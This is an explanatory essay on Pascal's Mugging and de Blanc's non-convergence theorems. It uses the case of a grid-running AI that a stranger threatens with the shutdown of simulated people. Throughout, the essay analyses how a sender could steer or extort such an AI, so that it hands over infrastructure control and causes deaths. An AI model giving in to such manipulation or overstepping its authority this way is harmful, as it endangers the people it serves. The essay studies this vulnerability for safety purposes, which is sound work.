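# Whether threats to shut down simulated people could control an AI that maximises expected utility

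## The threat, the AI it is aimed at, and the terms needed

A shutdown threat is a demand backed by a promise to end a computer simulation, and the lives of the people in it, if the other party refuses. Suppose an unknown sender messages an AI that runs a country's electricity grid. The sender demands control of the grid for a day and threatens otherwise to switch off a simulation in which 10^30 people are living, more than a hundred million trillion times the population of the Earth. The AI expects that handing over control would cause blackouts that kill about 1,000 people. It must decide whether to obey, but it cannot check whether the simulation exists.

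Most people would delete a message that threatened to shut down simulated people unless they handed over control. But an AI that multiplies probabilities by stakes, and sets no limit on the stakes, may conclude that it should comply. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the best-known case of this kind, in which a stranger demands only five dollars. The AI's reasoning depends on what it maximises and where it gets its probabilities.

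### Expected utility and prior probability

The AI in the example is an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers, and its probability function gives the probability of each outcome under each action, from 0 to 1. For each action, the AI multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. If utility is the number of lives saved, the AI would choose a 1% chance of saving 2,000 people over saving ten for certain, because 2,000 × 0.01 is 20.

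"Choose the act with the highest expected utility" is the slogan for expected utility theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to choose means to whatever ends one has. Much of the support for the theory comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A) acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, but an AI that gives some probability to every conceivable threat has infinitely many to consider. For gambles of that kind, the online essay *VNM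 agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* offers the same conclusion only as a hypothesis.

A bounded utility function has a finite best value and a finite worst value, however many lives are at stake. If the worst value is as bad as ten billion deaths at full weight, then 10^30 deaths and 10^40 deaths can both fall just short of it, and the AI will treat them as about equally bad. An unbounded utility function has no such floor. The simplest one gives every death the same weight, so a million deaths are a million times as bad as one. The AI running the grid has this function. Many people think morality requires equal weight, so the example can't be dismissed as a perverse design. But equal weight leads towards fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better.

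The AI also needs a prior probability for the sender's story, which is the probability it assigns before looking at any evidence and then revises as evidence comes in. One influential proposal, the simplicity prior (also called the Solomonoff prior), is based on the length of computer programs. A hypothesis about the world can be written as a program that generates everything the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and its prior probability halves with each additional bit. No machine can compute this prior exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, but it serves as an ideal for a reasoner with no other knowledge to start from.

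On this scale, an extra 66 bits, only about eight characters of computer text, makes a hypothesis start out about 10^-20 times as probable as its rival. The length of a program also has little to do with the size of the numbers it can produce, and Yudkowsky's case relies on this.

### The compliance rule

Let N be the number of simulated people and C the cost of obeying, measured in lives. Let p(refuse) be the probability that the simulated people die if the AI refuses, and p(obey) the probability that they die if it obeys. Counting each death as −1, the two options are worth:

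refusing: −p(refuse) × N

obeying: −p(obey) × N − C

Obeying has the higher expected utility when

(p(refuse) − p(obey)) × N > C.

In the grid example, N is 10^30 and C is 1,000. Suppose the AI thinks the probability that the simulated people die is 10^-20 higher if it refuses. Then obeying saves 10^30 × 10^-20 = 10^10 lives in expectation and loses 1,000, so the AI hands over the controls. It would do so for any difference above 10^-27. It obeys even though it is almost certain that the sender is lying, because its small remaining doubt is multiplied by 10^30 lives.

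The rule depends on how much obeying reduces the probability of the deaths, and it has no term for the sender's sincerity. Suppose a sender really does control the simulation, hates the people in it, and will probably switch it off whatever the AI does, so that the probability of the deaths is 0.9 either way. The people are in great danger, but the difference is zero and the AI should refuse. Now suppose a stranger is almost certainly inventing the whole thing, and the probability of the deaths is 3 × 10^-20 if the AI refuses and 2 × 10^-20 if it obeys. The difference is 10^-20 and the AI obeys. If a sender would instead punish obedience, the difference is negative, and obeying would be a mistake even if the AI gave up nothing by doing so.

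One objection is that the difference should be zero for claims this strange. For any action, such as typing a random string of letters, one can imagine a world in which it dooms 10^30 people and another in which it rescues them. There is no reason to think either world more likely, so the two cancel, and on this view the sender's message is no different. The usual answer is that people do what they have announced somewhat more often than they do the opposite, so a threat is at least weak evidence of what will follow a refusal. It would be stronger evidence if the same sender had made small threats before and kept to them every time.

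Nobody knows how beings who run universes behave, so perhaps none of this applies to them. That doubt is fair, but it helps the AI less than it seems to. The two probabilities have to agree to within 10^-27 before the threat stops working, and an AI that calculates them, instead of simply setting them equal, has no particular reason to find them that close. If the difference came out at −10^-20, the AI would refuse because complying would lead to ten billion more expected deaths, so its decision about the grid would still depend on its estimate of a stranger's whims.

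### Whether ending a simulation harms anyone

The calculation assumes that simulated people can be conscious, that ending their simulation harms them, and that the AI's goals count the harm. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions will think N should be zero.

Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that simulated people would act like real ones only if the computations behind their behaviour nearly matched those of a human mind. He argues that these people would also be conscious if mental states depend on computational structure and not on the material that carries it out, a premise known as substrate-independence. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tentatively accept that premise in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), while John Searle and others reject it. Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively propose that running a program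 twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, a threatener could reach a large N by copying the same people. If identical lives counted only once, he would have to simulate different people.

In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human, because full simulations of humans are conscious much as ordinary humans are and so matter as much. He asks anyone who balks at giving up a human life for computer processes to consider whether, if our world is a simulation, its makers may kill five of us to save one of their own. Chalmers also denies that a being must be able to suffer in order to matter. He imagines conscious creatures who feel neither pleasure nor pain, and thinks killing one to save an hour on the way to work would be monstrous. So shutting down a simulation would not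 be harmless just because it was instantaneous and nobody inside noticed or felt pain.

Stopping a program is not always like killing a person, though. A pause followed by a restart seems to take nothing from anyone. Computers commonly work in steps set by a clock and do nothing between them, so if every suspension were a death, a digital person on such a machine would die billions of times a second. The case is harder if someone halts a simulation, saves it to disk and never restarts it, and the disk eventually decays in a landfill. A natural view is that the harm occurs when the information can no longer be recovered. Restoring an older copy falls between a pause and a death. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, describes an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a five-month-old backup, with no memory of the months between. If the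 backup were ten years old, or dated from when she was five, the loss would look much more like death, and Schwitzgebel suggests that death would become a matter of degree. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend preferably keeping the full state of any AI that is terminated, so that it could be revived later.

Two arguments for playing down the harm of shutdown could also apply to killing people who are not simulated. Some people argue that a simulation is only a window onto a world that exists in the abstract, as the digits of pi do, so switching off the computer does not destroy that world. But every possible human life exists in the abstract in that sense, and this would not excuse murder. Others find shutdown less terrible because conscious life would go on elsewhere, perhaps including people very like those who died. Greene answers that many cosmologists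 believe the universe is infinite, in which case the same is true of destroying an unsimulated Earth.

The dispute may not change the AI's decision. Suppose, crudely, that the loss to each simulated person is proportional to the time since the last backup. Five months is about half of one per cent of an eighty-year life, so the expected saving in the grid example falls from ten billion lives to the equivalent of about fifty million. If the AI also gives only a one-in-a-hundred chance to simulated people being conscious at all, the expected saving falls to half a million, and the AI still obeys. Doubts about the moral status of simulations have to cut the stakes ten-million-fold before they change the decision, and the sender can offset even that by naming a larger N or threatening to erase the backups too.

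Whether the threat works also depends on the AI's goals. An AI that cared only about biological humans would be unmoved by it, but a sender who knew this could threaten biological humans, or anything else the AI's utility function measures. An AI that does care about simulated people would also have to count the deaths of any it might create itself. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that a sufficiently detailed model of a person may itself be a person, so that stopping and erasing it would be murder. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that forms trillions of hypotheses about people, each of them a person who dies when the AI discards it. The AI could cause such deaths even while working out what the sender is likely to do.

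### Long-shot threats, credible threats and two ways of being naive

The grid example is a long-shot threat, meaning one that is almost certainly false but whose claimed stakes are so large that multiplying them by their probability still gives a large number. Greene conservatively estimates that an advanced computer could simulate the whole of human history a million times every second. If about a hundred billion people have ever lived, that comes to 10^17 lives a second, and the computer would need over 300,000 years to simulate 10^30 lives. Anyone who claims to have that many people in a simulation is claiming far greater resources than the AI has reason to believe they have.

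A threat is credible if the AI has good reason to think the other party can and will carry it out. No large population of digital people is known to exist, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that where most people are digital, a breach of computer security could mean mass murder. Suppose that 100,000 digital people live in a data centre, and an intruder who has clearly taken control of it demands the same day of control over the grid. If obeying lowers the chance of the deaths by 50 percentage points, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation and lose 1,000. The AI would obey, and so might a decent human official. But if there are safe backups five months old, obeying would save only the equivalent of about 260 lives in expectation, fewer than the 1,000 lost, so the AI should refuse.

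The compliance rule treats the two kinds of threat alike. A credible threat against twenty billion people, with a difference of one half, has an expected saving of 10^10 lives, the same as the message about 10^30 people. But a long-shot threat works only if the AI's utility function keeps growing with the number of lives, while a credible threat also works on an AI whose concern for lives levels off at some high limit, provided the number of people in danger is well below that limit.

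Critics who call such an AI's decision theory naive may mean either of two faults. The theory may place no limit on the stakes, so that a large enough number outweighs any doubt. Or it may have the AI judge each threat only after it arrives, ignoring that the AI was worth threatening only because it was ready to give in. In this report, "naive decision theory" means maximising an unbounded utility under a simplicity prior while judging each threat only after it arrives.

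An AI can be vulnerable to extortion without letting tiny probabilities of vast stakes control its decisions, and vice versa. An AI with bounded utility, where the limit is far above 100,000 deaths, will still surrender the grid to the intruder in the data centre, and will do so again next week for anyone who has heard that it gave in. An AI with unbounded utility may refuse every extortionist if it follows a policy-based decision theory, which chooses the general rule with the best results, including the effects of how others react to the AI having that rule. But vast stakes can also depend on an improbable theory of physics, and these could still determine what the AI does, because there is no threatener to deter.

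## The original threat and why a simplicity prior does not defeat it (2007–2009)

Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging* on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix is the simulated world in the film of that name, so the stranger is claiming that our universe is a simulation, that he is in contact with someone outside it, and that the computers there can simulate practically any number of people. The title alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. The stranger names a finite number, so objections to reasoning with infinity don't apply to his threat.

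Yudkowsky was worried about what an AI would do. A person would laugh and plan for the most likely case, in which the stranger just wants the money. But a computer chip runs whatever code it has without first checking whether the results are sensible. If the code tells the AI to multiply probabilities by unlimited stakes, a philosopher who makes the threat as a joke might cause it to disregard everything else, including the fate of the Earth. The mugger could also demand more than five dollars. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, points out that the same reasoning would get him help with bombing buildings, and that he could come back until his victim had nothing left.

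Even an AI clever enough to be dangerous would need some standard by which the result was wrong before it could see that something had gone wrong. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, but he could not say what in his mind produced that judgement. A mind that reasoned strictly by the simplicity prior would lack whatever it was and would act on the answer it calculated. He had discussed a variant of the problem with three other people in the summer of 2006, and his post left the problem unsolved.

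The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a similar warning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks an AI's designers could badly misjudge which decision theory to give it. Their choice might determine whether the AI gives in to extortion and how it responds to tiny chances of enormous payoffs. He thinks a flawed decision theory could lead to disaster, possibly an existential catastrophe.

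### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

The number 3^^^^3 is in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^(3^(3^…)), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes

A tower of only four threes is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number in the stranger's threat, 3^^^^3, belongs to a sequence that starts with 3 and in which each later number is a tower of threes as high as the number before it. The second number is 3^^3, the third is 3^^^3, and 3^^^^3 is in position 3^^^3.

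A short program can nevertheless define 3^^^^3. It needs the number 3, the number of arrows, and a rule for building each arrow operation from the previous one. Adding another arrow hardly lengthens it. The program would take unimaginably long to finish, but the simplicity prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time or memory.

Yudkowsky concedes that the rest of the stranger's story is much more complicated than it sounds in English, so its prior probability is much lower than one would naively think. He therefore imagines a probability with a few million zeros after the decimal point, about as many as the Bible has characters. Multiplying the four-threes tower by that probability would remove a few million of its 3.6 trillion digits, or roughly one in a million. The effect on 3^^^^3 would be far smaller.

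His restatement of the problem, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), uses easier numbers. There the stranger offers to save lives in return for the five dollars, but the arithmetic is the same for a threat to end them. If the stranger mentions 10^100 lives, a sceptic can reasonably answer that a full description of his story would have to include the physics of the universe he claims to come from and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. Similarly, a program that simulated Thor's mind would be longer than one that simulated the equations of electromagnetism, even though Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning. If the description of the stranger's story is longer than 332 bits, its prior probability is below 10^-100, because 2^-332 is about 10^-100. At 400 bits, a threat to 10^100 lives would have an expected loss of about 4 × 10^-21 lives, much less than five dollars could save.

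This reply works for small numbers, and it may work for the grid example, where the AI obeys if the difference is above 10^-27. If the sender's story needs more than 90 bits, and the message does little to make it more believable, the difference is below 10^-27 and the AI keeps control of the grid.

The description length needed to bring the expected loss down to about one life rises with the number of lives as follows.

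| Lives at stake | Description length needed | In plain text, at 8 bits a character |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 bits | 8 characters |
| 10^30 | 100 bits | 13 characters |
| 10^100 | 332 bits | 42 characters |
| 10^(10^100) | about 3.3 × 10^100 bits | about 4 × 10^99 characters |

For a simplicity prior to cancel the stranger's change from 10^100 to 10^(10^100) lives, his story would need more than 10^100 bits, or more than 10^20 bits for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The change adds only one more exponentiation. If the original story takes 1,000 bits and the change adds a generous 50, the prior probability falls from about 10^-301 to about 10^-316, while the expected loss rises from 10^-201 lives to 10^(10^100 − 316). Yudkowsky's general point is that the prior falls exponentially with the length of the description, so the number of lives needs at least two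 exponentiations to grow faster than the prior shrinks.

One could give hypotheses a lower prior if they require a lot of computing. Yudkowsky considers this in the 2007 post and calls it a hack that solves the problem, but he doubts that it is true. An AI with such a prior would be safe from the stranger but would get most of astronomy wrong. The prior would favour the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than galaxies. It would also favour a universe that was only a rough simulation of one's own mind.

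Commenters on the post also objected to the number of people in the threat. One of them passed on Michael Vassar's suggestion that any number of identical lives should count as one, and argued that there cannot be 3^^^^3 different human beings. Nick Tarleton replied that the stranger could instead threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility under the victim's own utility function. Benquo objected that nobody knows what such a unit would be, and that a claim needs a meaning before it can have a probability. That seems right for a human being, but the AI has a numerical utility function, so the unit has a meaning for it, and if the function is unbounded below, some possible outcome is at least that bad.

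### Whether the opposite possibility cancels the threat

A familiar reply to Pascal's Wager is that there are many possible gods, one of whom might be what Yudkowsky calls Professor God, who lets only atheists into heaven. The rewards are all infinite and therefore the same size, so it is easy to say that they cancel. Several commenters answered the stranger in the same way, saying that he might kill the people if he does get his five dollars. One of them, Andrew, added that the numbers are all made up. Someone who can imagine 3^^^^3 deaths can equally well imagine a probability of one in 3^^^^3.

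Yudkowsky replied that the AI has to calculate the probability and can't simply choose one that small. A simplicity prior gives a story with a short description a probability far higher than one in 3^^^^3. He also asked why the two possibilities should cancel exactly when the AI isn't trying to make them cancel. Even if their probabilities differed by only 2^-(10^(10^100)), that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would still outweigh every ordinary consideration.

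Under a simplicity prior, the possibility that the stranger kills if he is refused probably isn't exactly cancelled by the possibility that he kills if he is paid, though the case for exact cancellation is better than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. Swapping two instructions in a program for the first possibility gives a program of the same length for the second. If these are the shortest descriptions of the two possibilities, the prior probabilities are exactly equal. But the two possibilities probably differ in other ways too. Wanting five dollars explains why somebody would threaten people who refuse to pay. A stranger who asks for money and then punishes those who hand it over needs some further motive, which takes extra bits to describe, and even one extra bit would make the second possibility half as probable as the first.

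The AI must also take the stranger's words into account as evidence, though commenters gave several reasons to think they are worthless. If he is telling the truth about what he is, statistics on how often people keep their word may not apply to him. If he isn't, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit. A being who could break the laws of physics would also seem to have better ways of getting five dollars. If such beings are less likely than liars to make this threat, hearing it should lower the AI's confidence that it is real.

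Another commenter supposed that the victim had seen the stranger carry out smaller threats. The reply was that a friend who started talking like this would much more probably have a brain disease that made him lie. Most of us would surely agree, but the AI can also give that explanation a probability extremely close to 1 and still find that the tiny remaining probability determines its decision.

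A participant in a later online discussion, *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, doubted that "cheap and familiar statements" would change the probability much, since everyone has already heard of the possibility. He concluded that anyone vulnerable to the stranger could "mug" himself without help. Whether someone could control the AI with a threat depends on how its estimate changes when the threat is made.

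If the stranger's threat doesn't change the probability that refusing will lead to the deaths, it gives the AI no reason to obey, although the AI may already be devoting itself to some equally improbable catastrophe that nobody has mentioned. If the threat raises that probability by any amount worth calculating, the AI obeys. If the AI takes the threat as evidence that refusing makes the deaths less likely, the stranger can learn this and demand the opposite of what he wants. Yudkowsky called such a negative difference the "same problem". The commenters make a good case that the threat is weak evidence, but this protects the AI only if the effect on the probability is exactly zero or shrinks as fast as the number of lives grows.

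### Bostrom's mugger and Baumann's reply

In 2009 Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, for the philosophy journal *Analysis*, and credited Yudkowsky with the name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks a larger repayment is less likely to arrive and doubts that the mugger has that much.

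The mugger then says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal values each extra day as much as the last, without limit. Pascal puts the probability at 1 in 10^16 that the mugger has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10^18 days for it. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days, less the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

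The mugger's only threat is to shoot Pascal, and it fails because the mugger has no gun. The deal that Pascal accepts involves no threat and no simulation. Pascal simply states his odds, without deriving them from a simplicity prior. He loses because his utility function is unbounded and he is willing to name the odds before he hears the offer. If he had said one in 10^20, the mugger could have offered 10^22 days.

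The philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this order of events in a reply in the same issue. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he found it extremely implausible that the probability of payment should be independent of the amount. In his view, the chance of receiving 1,000 days should be lower than the chance of receiving ten. Pascal had reasoned this way about the money, and Baumann thought he should have continued to do so.

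How much this helps depends on how quickly the probability falls as the offer grows. If the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the offer, a mugger who offers a million times as many days is a thousand times less likely to deliver them. The expected gain still grows a thousandfold, so he can succeed by raising his offer enough. If the probability is inversely proportional to the offer itself, the expected gain stays the same, and a Pascal who refuses one offer can refuse every larger one.

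A defender of the mugger can reply that Pascal's odds were for a single hypothesis, that the mugger can and will deliver anything he promises. If that is true, he will deliver 10^18 days as readily as ten. Baumann could answer that an extravagant promise is a sign of lying, since a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. That is sensible advice about human muggers, but it needs the probability to fall steadily as the promise grows, and a simplicity prior does not make it do so. Descriptions of an honest Operator and of a liar who name the same number must both include that number, which adds about the same length to each and so largely drops out of the comparison. Large numbers can also be simpler than small ones. Writing out a typical 200-digit number with no pattern takes more than 600 bits, many more than it takes to define 10^(10^100).

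The AI would need a different prior for the threat's probability to fall steadily as the number of threatened people grows. That prior could perhaps be based on the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that few people are ever in a position to affect so many others.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that 10^18 days is far too small a number to show the problem he had in mind. He would give less than one chance in 10^18 that a random person runs the universe, and about 60 bits of complexity are enough to justify that. This is a little unfair to the dialogue, because Bostrom's mugger could have made a larger offer. But it shows that larger offers remain a problem after Baumann's reply, since a Pascal who waits to hear the offer can turn down 10^18 days on grounds of complexity alone, but not 10^(10^100) days.

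Yudkowsky also regrets that people came to call any appeal to high stakes a Pascal's mugging, even when the probability was not low. He thinks his 2007 post was partly to blame for another misunderstanding, because it made the mugger look essential. An AI that considers every hypothesis will consider some in which 3^^4 lives are at stake, then 3^^5, and so on, even if nobody threatens it. The probabilities shrink too slowly to offset the growing number of lives. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, soon proved a related result about expected utilities that never converge.

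## The proof that expected utilities fail to converge (2007–2009)

An expected utility is a sum over every hypothesis the AI considers. The sum has a definite value only if it converges, meaning that the running total approaches one finite number as the AI adds more hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 2^-n, and some action has utility 4^n if that hypothesis is true. The probabilities add up to 1, but each product of probability and utility is 2^-n × 4^n = 2^n. The AI adds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the total passes every finite number. Calling the expected utility infinite would not let the AI rank this action against a second one with utility 4^n + 1. Both would have infinite expected utility, even though the second is better whichever hypothesis is true.

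If the signs alternate instead, the utilities are −4, 16, −64, 256 and so on. The products are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, and the running total goes −2, 2, −6, 10, −22, 42. Its swings keep growing, so it never converges, and the action has no expected utility, finite or infinite.

A sum can also fail less visibly, by converging to a total that depends on the order of its terms. The online essay *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* keeps the same probabilities but makes the utilities (−2)^n/n, which gives the series −1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms come to about −0.69. Added with four positive terms after each negative one, they come to 0. Hypotheses have no obvious order, so it is hard to say which total is right.

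These utilities were chosen so that the expected utility would not converge. De Blanc proved that if an AI has a simplicity prior and an unbounded utility function that meets certain conditions, its expected utilities fail to converge whatever it is deciding.

### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that performs an action and receives a perception from its environment on each turn. An environment is a rule that fixes each perception from the agent's actions so far, and a policy is a rule that fixes each action from what has happened so far. Together they determine everything the agent will ever perceive. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it judges a policy by averaging the resulting utility over all possible environments.

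The agent must give some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. There must also be a computable rule that gives, for any such program, a positive number no larger than the probability of its environment. The simplicity prior meets this condition even though no machine can compute it exactly, because any program for an environment gives a lower bound on that environment's probability.

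Utility depends only on the agent's endless sequence of perceptions. De Blanc assumes that a program can find, for any level of utility, a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much whatever comes afterwards. The whole utility function doesn't have to be computable. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of green lights it sees before the first red one. A million green lights followed by a red one guarantee a utility of a million, and a program can write out such a string for any other number.

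Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If a program can also find strings that guarantee arbitrarily bad outcomes, then by the same argument every expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. An agent that faces both unlimited gains and losses therefore has no defined expected utilities.

### Why the terms do not shrink

The proof depends on utilities growing faster than the probabilities shrink. De Blanc numbers all computer programs and lets B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces, ignoring programs that never finish. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.

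To see why, suppose some computable function f stayed at or above B from some point on. Adding a large enough constant c would make f(n) + c exceed B(n) for every n. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene lets one write a program that uses its own number, so some program, number m, outputs f(m) + c. But this is one of the first m programs, so B(m) must be at least f(m) + c, which contradicts the assumption that f(m) + c exceeds B(m).

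De Blanc then builds an environment for each number j. He wraps the program that outputs B(j) in a longer program, which computes B(j), searches for a string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility, and feeds the string to the agent whatever the agent does. The string begins with everything the agent has already perceived, so the environment fits all its evidence. In the example of the lights, the rest of the string would be at least B(j) green lights and then a red one.

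The wrapping is mechanical, so a computable function r(j) can be chosen such that the jth environment has a probability of at least 1/r(j). B exceeds r infinitely often. Whenever it does,

probability × utility ≥ (1/r(j)) × B(j) ≥ 1.

Since B grows without limit, these cases include infinitely many different environments. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot converge.

More evidence would not help the agent. A hypothesis that predicted the evidence with certainty is at least as probable afterwards as before, and de Blanc can build such hypotheses for any finite history, so the sum would still diverge however long the agent observed the world.

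De Blanc had already proved a simpler version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In it, the agent submits a single whole number to its environment and receives another, and its utility depends only on the number it receives. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, then for any number the agent has not yet tried, infinitely many terms of the expected-utility sum are at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum cannot converge. He concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The 2009 version covers an agent that acts repeatedly, and it distinguishes an infinite expected utility from an undefined one.

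### An undefined choice and a choice the sender controls

An ideal agent of this kind neither obeys nor refuses a shutdown threat, because the compliance rule requires comparing two expected utilities that are undefined. The agent therefore has no ranking of the two options, whereas an indifferent agent would rank them as equal. It also can't rank its options in any other decision, including those it faced before the message arrived, such as whether to open it. The sender can't control the agent, because changing the probability or the stakes of one hypothesis cannot make a divergent sum converge.

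The same problem can arise if the agent sums only the differences in utility between obeying and refusing. De Blanc's environments should drop out of this sum because they treat the agent the same way whatever it does, but his construction is easy to vary. For each j there is also an environment that delivers B(j) if the agent obeys and some fixed amount if it refuses, and another that does the reverse. By the same reasoning, the sum of the differences then has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1, so it doesn't converge either. Pairing the two kinds of environment would help only if their probabilities matched almost perfectly, and the simplicity prior gives little reason to expect that.

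Unlike the ideal agents in de Blanc's theorems, a real machine has to stop adding at some point, so it always has a total. The theorems don't cover such a machine, so we can only infer what it would do. Suppose the alternating series at the start of this section gives the value of obeying, and refusing is worth zero under every hypothesis. The machine's choice then depends on where it stops adding.

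| Last hypothesis considered | Contribution to the value of obeying | Running total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | refuse |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | obey |
| 3 | −8 | −6 | refuse |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | obey |
| 5 | −32 | −22 | refuse |
| 6 | 64 | 42 | obey |

The last hypothesis the machine considers always determines its decision, because it contributes more than all the earlier ones combined. If the machine stops at the fifth only because it hasn't thought of the sixth, a sender can reverse its decision by describing the sixth, without having to convince it that the sixth is likely. Somebody else could then reverse the decision again by describing the seventh, so control would pass to whoever had most recently named a large enough number.

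A machine that worked through a fixed list of hypotheses would be harder to steer this way. A message of 1,000 characters contains 8,000 bits, so a program not much longer than that can produce any number the message defines. A machine that had checked every program of up to, say, 10,000 bits would probably have already considered the sender's hypothesis, along with others that involve far larger numbers. But there are about 2^10,000 such programs, too many for any computer to check. A practical machine needs another source of hypotheses, and the messages it receives are an obvious one.

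The ideal agent therefore has no defined choice, but a real machine may have a definite choice that a stranger can determine. A designer who saw the machine give clear answers might wrongly conclude that de Blanc's result had no practical importance. A participant in a 2011 discussion of the theorem, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, suggested a rule of thumb that something that blows up at an infinite limit may also blow up at a point one can reach in practice.

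### Four ways to avoid the theorem

De Blanc ends his 2009 paper by asking which assumption to give up. He thinks the most questionable one may be that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family and friends instead of about them. Such an agent wouldn't care about simulated people it never perceives, so a threat would have to be aimed at its perceptions. It would also serve people poorly. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) points out that an agent that cares only about its inputs would tamper with them if it could, to observe good things without bringing any about.

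The AI that runs the electricity grid cares about deaths whether or not it perceives them, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it. According to the LessWrong wiki's page on *Pascal's Mugging*, people sometimes misread de Blanc's result as covering every unbounded utility function over outcomes. De Blanc says only that the argument might extend to more of them.

An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, attempts such an extension. It describes a program that contains a record of everything the AI has observed, computes m^^^m for some m, and then simulates that many long, happy human lives. Specifying m takes about log m bits, so the prior probability of this universe is proportional to 1/m. The number of lives grows far faster than m, so the expected utility summed over all values of m diverges, even if the AI never perceives any of these people.

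The draft assumes that every copy of a life counts equally. It also assumes that the computation of m^^^m takes place in a workspace that isn't part of the real universe, which its author admits may be a weird metaphysical claim. Neither assumption seems essential. The argument needs only a short way to specify universes of enormous value, and an unbounded utility function that counts lives provides one. Caring about the world instead of perceptions is a good idea for other reasons, but it probably doesn't give the grid AI a convergent expected utility.

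De Blanc next suggests an uncomputable utility function. His example sets utility equal to the complexity of the perceptions, measured in bits. Complexity has no upper limit, but no program can find strings that are guaranteed to exceed any given complexity, so the theorem doesn't apply. He says that every policy then has a finite expected utility.

That is true for the sample prior in his paper, where the ith program gets a weight of 2^-i, but it may not be for a simplicity prior. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so his sample weights fall far faster with length than a simplicity prior does. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that expected complexity diverges under a prior that halves with each bit of complexity and counts only programs that finish within a time limit. The same seems likely for the agent de Blanc has in mind. In any case, an uncomputable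 utility function would be of little use to the grid AI. Its designers want it to count lives, and a computer can count the people in a world from a description of it.

The AI could also consider fewer hypotheses. The man who started the 2011 thread thought he had found a counterexample to the theorem this way. He chose a list of possible worlds in which the ith had probability 3/4^i and a utility of at most 2^i, so that expected utility was at most 3. Commenters pointed out that de Blanc's agent must give positive probability to every computable environment that fits its evidence, and that the list left out nearly all of them. He accepted the correction.

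His example does work for an agent that can give zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that nobody has ruled them out. One commenter's example of such a hypothesis was that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. But an AI that starts by giving a hypothesis zero probability can never raise that probability, whatever it later sees, so its designers would have to be sure they had excluded nothing true. A shorter list of hypotheses makes the sum converge but doesn't make the AI safe. If the list includes the sender's story, the AI has well-defined expected utilities and still hands over the grid.

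Another commenter thought the theorem was easy to "oversell". He objected to its requirement for a computable lower bound on every hypothesis's probability. The bound must return a number for each program, even though nobody can tell in general whether a program defines a hypothesis. Someone else proposed dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility, so that probability times utility would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive hypotheses. De Blanc's lower bound rules that out, because one can't compute the utility a program delivers if the program may never finish.

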